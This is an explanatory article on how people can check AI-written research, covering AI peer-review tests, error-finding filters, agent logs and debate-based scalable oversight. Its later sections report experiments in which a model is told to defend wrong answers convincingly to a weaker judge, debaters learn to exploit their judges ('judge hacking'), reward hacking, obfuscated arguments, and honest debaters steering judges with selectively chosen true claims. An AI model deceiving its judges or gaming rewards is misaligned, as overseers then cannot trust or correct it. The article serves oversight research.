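Most scientific claims have no formal statement, so a proof-checking kernel cannot do even the routine part of the checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. Still, the study shows that working code is weak evidence of a good answer, because someone has to judge whether the experiment addresses the question. Most AI-written papers will not have readers as well placed to do this as the original authors were.

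In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody knew in early October what the new system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR is a reason to run experiments, and only experiments can show whether the enzymes cut DNA, defend the cell or do something else.

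People also disputed whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic replied in *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Laboratory tests cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what led the agents to look where they did.

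Experts responded much more quickly to Anthropic's results in cryptography. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that should take 2^128 steps to break, for example, would take only 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Their decision is strong evidence that the attack works, because they knew the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for a mistake.

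On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model had found the results, and the proof checker Lean had checked the proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n = 1,024, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is 2^100 steps, while a running time of 2^n is 2^1,024 steps.

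Lean could confirm the theorems, but people also needed to know whether the algorithm threatened systems already in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, took up that question almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards. NIST, the US standards agency, reached a similar view three days later. The panel could work quickly because Lean had already done the long part of the checking. The experts only had to answer a narrow question about two published standards, whereas they could not narrow down the function of an unknown enzyme in this way by reading.

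### How well reviewers find errors

Without a proof checker, journals rely on reviewers, and some now use AI systems as well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a known-answer test of these systems. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and counted how many each system found. He made some errors by changing the text and others by deleting something a reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measurement.

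| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments made on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven systems together | 93 | |

Using several systems helped a great deal, but less than it would have if they had been independent. Seven errors in 100 escaped all eleven systems, compared with the roughly one in 6,500 expected if each had missed errors at its own rate and for unrelated reasons. All seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the information about preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. No system reported either omission. Agreement among AI reviewers that a paper is sound is therefore poor evidence that nothing is missing from it.

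The test did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper, and apart from those on planted errors, nobody knows how many were right. A user would have to read them all. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the results by hand, so small differences between systems mean little.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI systems. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from these reviews for correctness, importance and supporting evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two AI systems did about as well as the best-rated human.

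This comparison favours the AI systems in one way, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while an average human review contained about nine. A reviewer who includes every small point will have a lower average than one who picks out the five best. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans, often because they did not know the conventions of a subfield or lost track of material spread over several files.

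About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, so adding one AI system to a human panel seems useful. Adding a second is less useful, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of humans. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them. Human reviewers are also an uncertain standard. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

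The scientists in the study spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, an average of nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about eight hours to evaluate the 51 comments that GPT-5.5 made on an average paper in Litvak's test.

### Pointing to one suspected error

It may be easier to judge a specific objection than a whole paper. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses this idea to reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach an expert. One AI system looks for possible errors in a proof. It examines the whole text, then splits it into two parts and examines each, and keeps splitting until it reaches single steps. A second system receives one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. The method rejects a proof if the second system confirms any serious error,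 and experts read the proofs that remain.

The same language model was much better at judging single suspected errors than whole solutions to research-level problems. Its AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.90 for single errors and 0.68 for whole solutions.

The benefit to an expert depends on how rare correct solutions are. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, r the share of wrong ones the method rejects, and m the share of correct ones it rejects by mistake. For each correct solution that gets through, an expert has to read on average

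1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

solutions. The table uses the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured on the research-level problems with a deliberately weak model. It assumes that one solution in twenty is correct and that the method loses 5% of the correct ones.

| Method | Wrong solutions rejected | Solutions an expert reads for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 20 |
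| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 36% | 13.8 |
| Finding errors, then checking each | 58% | 9.4 |
| The same, after training the checker | 62% | 8.5 |

This saves the expert more than half of the reading, but most of the solutions that reach the expert are still wrong. If the checker mainly misjudges unusual proofs, the correct solutions it rejects could also be more important than average.

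An expert can also take over the second step. The AI system names the line it suspects, and the expert only has to decide whether that line is wrong. Nie and colleagues report that some researchers confirmed errors that the method had found in their published papers. They also report that it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined. Mistakes can sometimes be repaired, as they were in 14 of OpenAI's papers. Experiments with AI debate, in which two systems argue before a person, rest on a similar hope that people can judge a narrow disagreement even when they cannot judge the whole argument.

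The approach suits proofs because each step should follow from what comes before, so a checker can point to the step where there is a gap. When a paper on an experiment omits something, there may be no particular line to point to.

### What logs and code add

A person can sometimes find analyses that a paper left out by checking the records behind it. If an agent analyses data containing no real effect in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one analysis finds an "effect" is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only that analysis, every sentence in the paper may be accurate even though the conclusion is worthless. Someone who reads the agent's log can see that it ran 20 analyses and discount the result.

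Readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how many attempts came before it, whereas interpreting a p-value requires knowing what else the researchers tried. OpenAI's model published nothing on more than 3,600 of the problems it was given, but that does not affect whether its proofs of the others are valid.

Code can also reveal details missing from a paper. In one example from Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer examined a method for simulating how molecules move. The program repeatedly solves a matrix equation that becomes unreliable if two stored molecular shapes are nearly the same. The manuscript contained no mention of a safeguard against this, and a reviewer without the code could only have asked whether one existed. The AI reviewer read the code and found that the program passed the matrix straight to a standard solver. The solver failed in a small test with a matrix of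 the problematic kind. About three-quarters of the 82 papers came with code, but human reviewers often lack the time to inspect it.

Logs could also help with disputes about credit. Mestre suspects that people guided Anthropic's 950 agents, and records of the instructions people gave the agents and the order in which they searched would be direct evidence on this. A summary written afterwards is less useful because its author, whether a person or an AI system, can leave out the same things as the paper. Records that the computer makes automatically while the agents work are harder to edit selectively. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its results, and Leech and colleagues object that the "reasoning traces" published with them are compressed summaries.

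Nobody could read such records from beginning to end, since the search for the enzyme system alone took about 20,000 agent-hours. People can still look for particular things in them, such as how many analyses an agent ran, whether it changed its rules for excluding data after seeing a result, and who first suggested a line of search. They can also rerun the code, but a faithful rerun will repeat any flaw in the original measurements. Fukui points out that no machine can decide whether a measurement captured what the researchers said it did. Someone usually has to collect new data to find out.

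## Experiments in judging AI systems through debate

A reviewer of an AI-written paper can mostly use only what the paper contains, but someone who can question the system that produced a result may learn more, even if the system is far more capable in the subject. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people could not do or fully assess themselves. Computer scientists have proved that such supervision can work for certain tasks. Researchers have also tried it on less clearly defined questions, with mixed results.

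### Checking a product without multiplying

It is sometimes much cheaper to check an answer than to produce it. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

You find each number in the product by combining a row of A with a column of B. For example, the bottom right number is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose an AI system reports a table C with 51 in place of 50.

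Freivalds's test picks a random vector r, a short list of 0s and 1s, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is the true product, the two results are always equal. For r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), so A(Br) is (41, 93). Cr is (41, 94), so C is wrong. The vector (0, 1) also shows the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't, because they multiply the wrong number by zero. The error goes undetected for two of the four vectors, so the probability that ten random tests all miss it is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024.

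A false product of any size can pass for at most half of the vectors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a short proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They choose a wrong number in C and fix every entry of the vector except the one that multiplies it. Switching that entry between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in the wrong number's row, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices.

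Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, because the product has a million entries and each needs a thousand. One test of the AI system's answer, C, multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes at most 3 million multiplications. Ten tests take at most 30 million, at least 97% fewer than the school method. The person running the tests does not need to know how the AI system found C or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

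The test works because even a single wrong number shows up in at least half of the possible checks. Few tasks are like this.

### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general theory of such checks, called interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has little computing power but always follows the rules. The method must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. For example, ten rounds of Freivalds's test always accept a true product and accept a false one with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

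A verifier can check far more by asking several rounds of questions. A prover who lies in one answer may have to lie again to stay consistent, until one of the lies is about something simple enough for the verifier to calculate. Computer scientists later proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

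These results assume a precisely defined problem and a verifier who makes no mistakes. Neither assumption holds when a person judges a research plan, because no formula defines a good plan and people make mistakes.

### Two systems and one judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions of this kind. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain that each debater is supposed to focus on a flaw in the other's argument and narrow the disagreement until it is simple enough for a person to settle. Suppose a claim rests on 100 sub-claims, each of these rests on another 100, and each of those rests on 100 more, making a million claims at the bottom level. If the opponent picks out a false sub-claim at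 each level, the judge has to examine only one of the million.

To expose a false claim in a debate, the opponent must know which sub-claim is false. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that it may not, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which a debater splits a false claim into many sub-claims so that only one of its answers is wrong, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. The opponent may be sure that the argument fails somewhere, but with 100 sub-claims a guess has a 1% chance of being right. If it guesses wrong, the judge examines a sound sub-claim and sides with the debater who made the false claim.

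Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed that the opponent should instead estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. According to Li and colleagues, this works on average for claims that can be split so that a few mistakes among the sub-claims do not overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same claims but gives a guarantee for each one.

In an example based on theirs, an AI system called Alice defends a claim that the judge will accept if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Her opponent, Bob, has a better than one in four chance of finding a mistake by picking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he picks ten. If there are three levels of evidence, with each verdict resting on 99 items in the level below, his chance on each attempt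 is still about 1 in 64. He would then need about 190 attempts for a 95% chance, far fewer than the roughly 970,000 items at the bottom level.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to make it false, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Li and colleagues think this rule is natural where each step depends on a person's fuzzy judgement, and it seems sensible for evidence of this kind. But it would rule out a typical mathematical proof, because one false step can ruin the whole argument. People can check such proofs with a proof assistant, but neither method helps with an argument that is both fragile and informal.

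Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers but has no known structure. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated it this way.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

The theory does not establish how well people judge debates. Researchers first tested this with questions about long passages of text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study discussed below, reviews this work. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer such questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judges could not see, and the judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI systems also helped weaker AI judges who could not see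 the text. But when Kenton and colleagues let AI judges see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that hiding the text is an artificial obstacle, and proposes that the two systems try to resolve their disagreement, using methods from human mediation, instead of trying to win. The objection is partly right. A judge who cannot see the text may benefit from debate mainly because the debaters quote the relevant lines. In that case, the results are little guide to whether debate helps someone who has the evidence but cannot understand it. Still, hiding the text resembles some real situations, since a person with an hour to review a million lines of code cannot read most of them.

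### People judging scientific claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on the debaters knowing more than the judges, instead of giving the debaters hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that in 2022 Frontier became the first public exascale computer, one that can do 10^18 calculations a second. The false one called it the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower.

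The team recruited people online and told them not to look anything up. Participants chose which of two statements they believed, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy that defended either the true or the false statement. Researchers call this consultancy. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments.

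| What people did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate; majority vote in groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
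| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the team corrected for running many tests, only the second row and the two voting rows showed a statistically significant improvement.

The 57.6% comes from 92 people and is not much better than tossing a coin. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. This group also started below 50%, so its score would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had only confused people and made them guess again.

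How people changed their answers is better evidence that the debate helped. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. People who were guessing again would have abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, the rates were roughly equal, with 16 of the 39 who were wrong switching to the right answer and 18 of the 41 who were right switching to the wrong one. The adviser raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. Among people who read a debate, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

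People's existing beliefs mattered a great deal. Before the debate, the team asked them about general facts, such as whether humans had ever built an exascale computer. Among those who got the general fact wrong, the share who chose the correct specific statement rose from 20.0% before the debate to 44.4% after it, so most were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends to related questions, because people who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the same one. The evidence is weak, because the 58.4% was not significantly above chance and the estimated difference between the two groups ranged from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

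### What voting adds

The voting groups never met. The team formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Voting helps if people are more often right than wrong and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

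If three people vote independently and each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352. Majority voting therefore strengthens whatever tendency people already have to be right or wrong, and before the debate the groups would have voted wrongly more than half the time.

Discussing the debate with one another barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A supervisor may therefore do better to collect separate verdicts than to hold a meeting. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, but those with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time. Only 27.6% of the judges were that confident, so a supervisor who relied on them would have to settle most questions in some other way.

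### What the human results leave open

Even the best method in the table was wrong about a third of the time, so a supervisor could not safely approve a medical treatment based on its verdict. The method might still be useful for training, where a developer can average over many judgments, but only if it does not always err towards the same kind of wrong answer.

The questions also differed from those that supervisors most need help with, because each was about a fact that people could have looked up and took no long chain of reasoning to answer. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. At least one "true" statement is imprecise. It says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban applied only to flights over US territory, as one of the debaters explained.

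Perhaps the largest gap is that nobody had trained these debaters to win. Developers want to reward AI systems for winning debates, hoping this will make them honest. A system trained for long enough might instead learn to exploit its judges' common mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which this kind of training, with a weaker AI judge, improved accuracy on mathematical problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced a related problem, where a system earns its reward without doing the task properly. An experiment with untrained debaters cannot show which effect would be stronger with human judges.

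### AI systems as judges

People cannot judge every answer a system gives during training, so developers would like weaker AI systems to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be misled by it.

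Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. The team told some judges on each panel to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in holding the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion made the mixed panels of seven more accurate. Copies of one model are not independent judges, so adding more copies does not remove the faults they share.

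Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what makes the difference, using programming problems and coloured-grid puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, another copy of the model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer. The debaters chose their own positions, which makes the single adviser a fairer comparison than one that has to defend the false answer half of the time.

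The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the team added a critic. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the debates where its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge did its own checking |
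|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic and tended to summarise what the two sides had said. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both merely reflect more capable models. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge simpler instructions.

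Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the pairs that improved, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read the whole debate. A critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and a judge can work through that input without further argument. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that a model judges one suspected error better than a whole solution.

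The result may not carry over to a question such as whether an experiment is worth doing. A critic might object that the experiment overlooks a likely cause of the effect. Judging that objection means deciding how likely the cause is, and there may be no small calculation that settles it. Elasky and colleagues hope a critic could still help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller objections, but they did not test this.

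### Why more checks reject more true claims

People need checks with known error rates if debate is to give them more than a better chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues work out what such checks could guarantee when a fallible person questions a single AI system. The system's explanation does not have to reflect how it reached its answer, as long as the person can check that the explanation supports the claim.

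Each check needs two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check the person bungles ends in a pass, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Suppose someone uses Freivalds's test, for which q is 1/2, and does each test correctly 99% of the time. A false product passes one test with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, so it passes n tests with probability at most 0.505ⁿ. If the AI system always responds properly, a true product passes all n tests with probability at least 0.99ⁿ.

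| Tests | Chance of accepting a false product, at most | Chance of rejecting a true product, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 18.2% |

Each extra test gives the person another chance to slip, and one slip can be enough to reject a true product. Five tests keep both error rates below the supervisor's 5% limit, but four or six do not. Tired people slip more often, so a longer review could be worse than this simple calculation suggests. A sensible person would probably repeat a failed test before rejecting the product, but the protocol does not allow retests. Allowing them would prevent many true products from being rejected, though it would add work and slightly raise the chance of accepting a false one.

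Other tasks are much less favourable. In another of their examples, an AI system claims that a conference schedule with ten sessions has no conflicts. The organiser can list 100 requirements, for example that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and check one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, she needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, but her own mistakes would almost certainly make a good schedule fail at least one of them. At 99.9% accuracy, she would still need about 300 checks, and under their guarantee she could still reject about a quarter of the good schedules. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better.

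Both examples split into a complete set of small checks, and every false claim fails at least one of them. An error in the matrix product makes at least half the checks fail, but an error in the schedule may make only one in a hundred fail. For a claim such as "this drug is safe", nobody can write a complete list of requirements, so the calculation cannot be done. A person also has to judge whether the list matches the original claim, as with a Lean proof.

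The value of c is also hard to justify, because it must hold however the AI system presents its answers, including when it presents accurate answers confusingly. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people can carry out such checks. The figures of 90% and 99% are only illustrations.

Zhang and colleagues ran tests with an AI system in the person's place, though it asked its own questions and did not follow their rules for checks. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of these answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers without any change and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval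 was no evidence that an answer was correct. A verifier that cannot tell which details matter may ask about the parts it understands and find nothing wrong with them.

### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled on other points. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that honest debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. For example, an AI system might correctly persuade a judge that a drug lowers blood pressure by citing only accurate studies, but choose ones that make the manufacturer look unusually careful. The judge might then trust the company's next drug more than the evidence warrants.

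Checking each statement would not reveal what the first system left out, because every statement is true. An opponent could point out the omission, but has little reason to if it does not affect who wins. Holland and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers evaluate what a judge learns from the whole exchange, as well as whether the verdict is correct.
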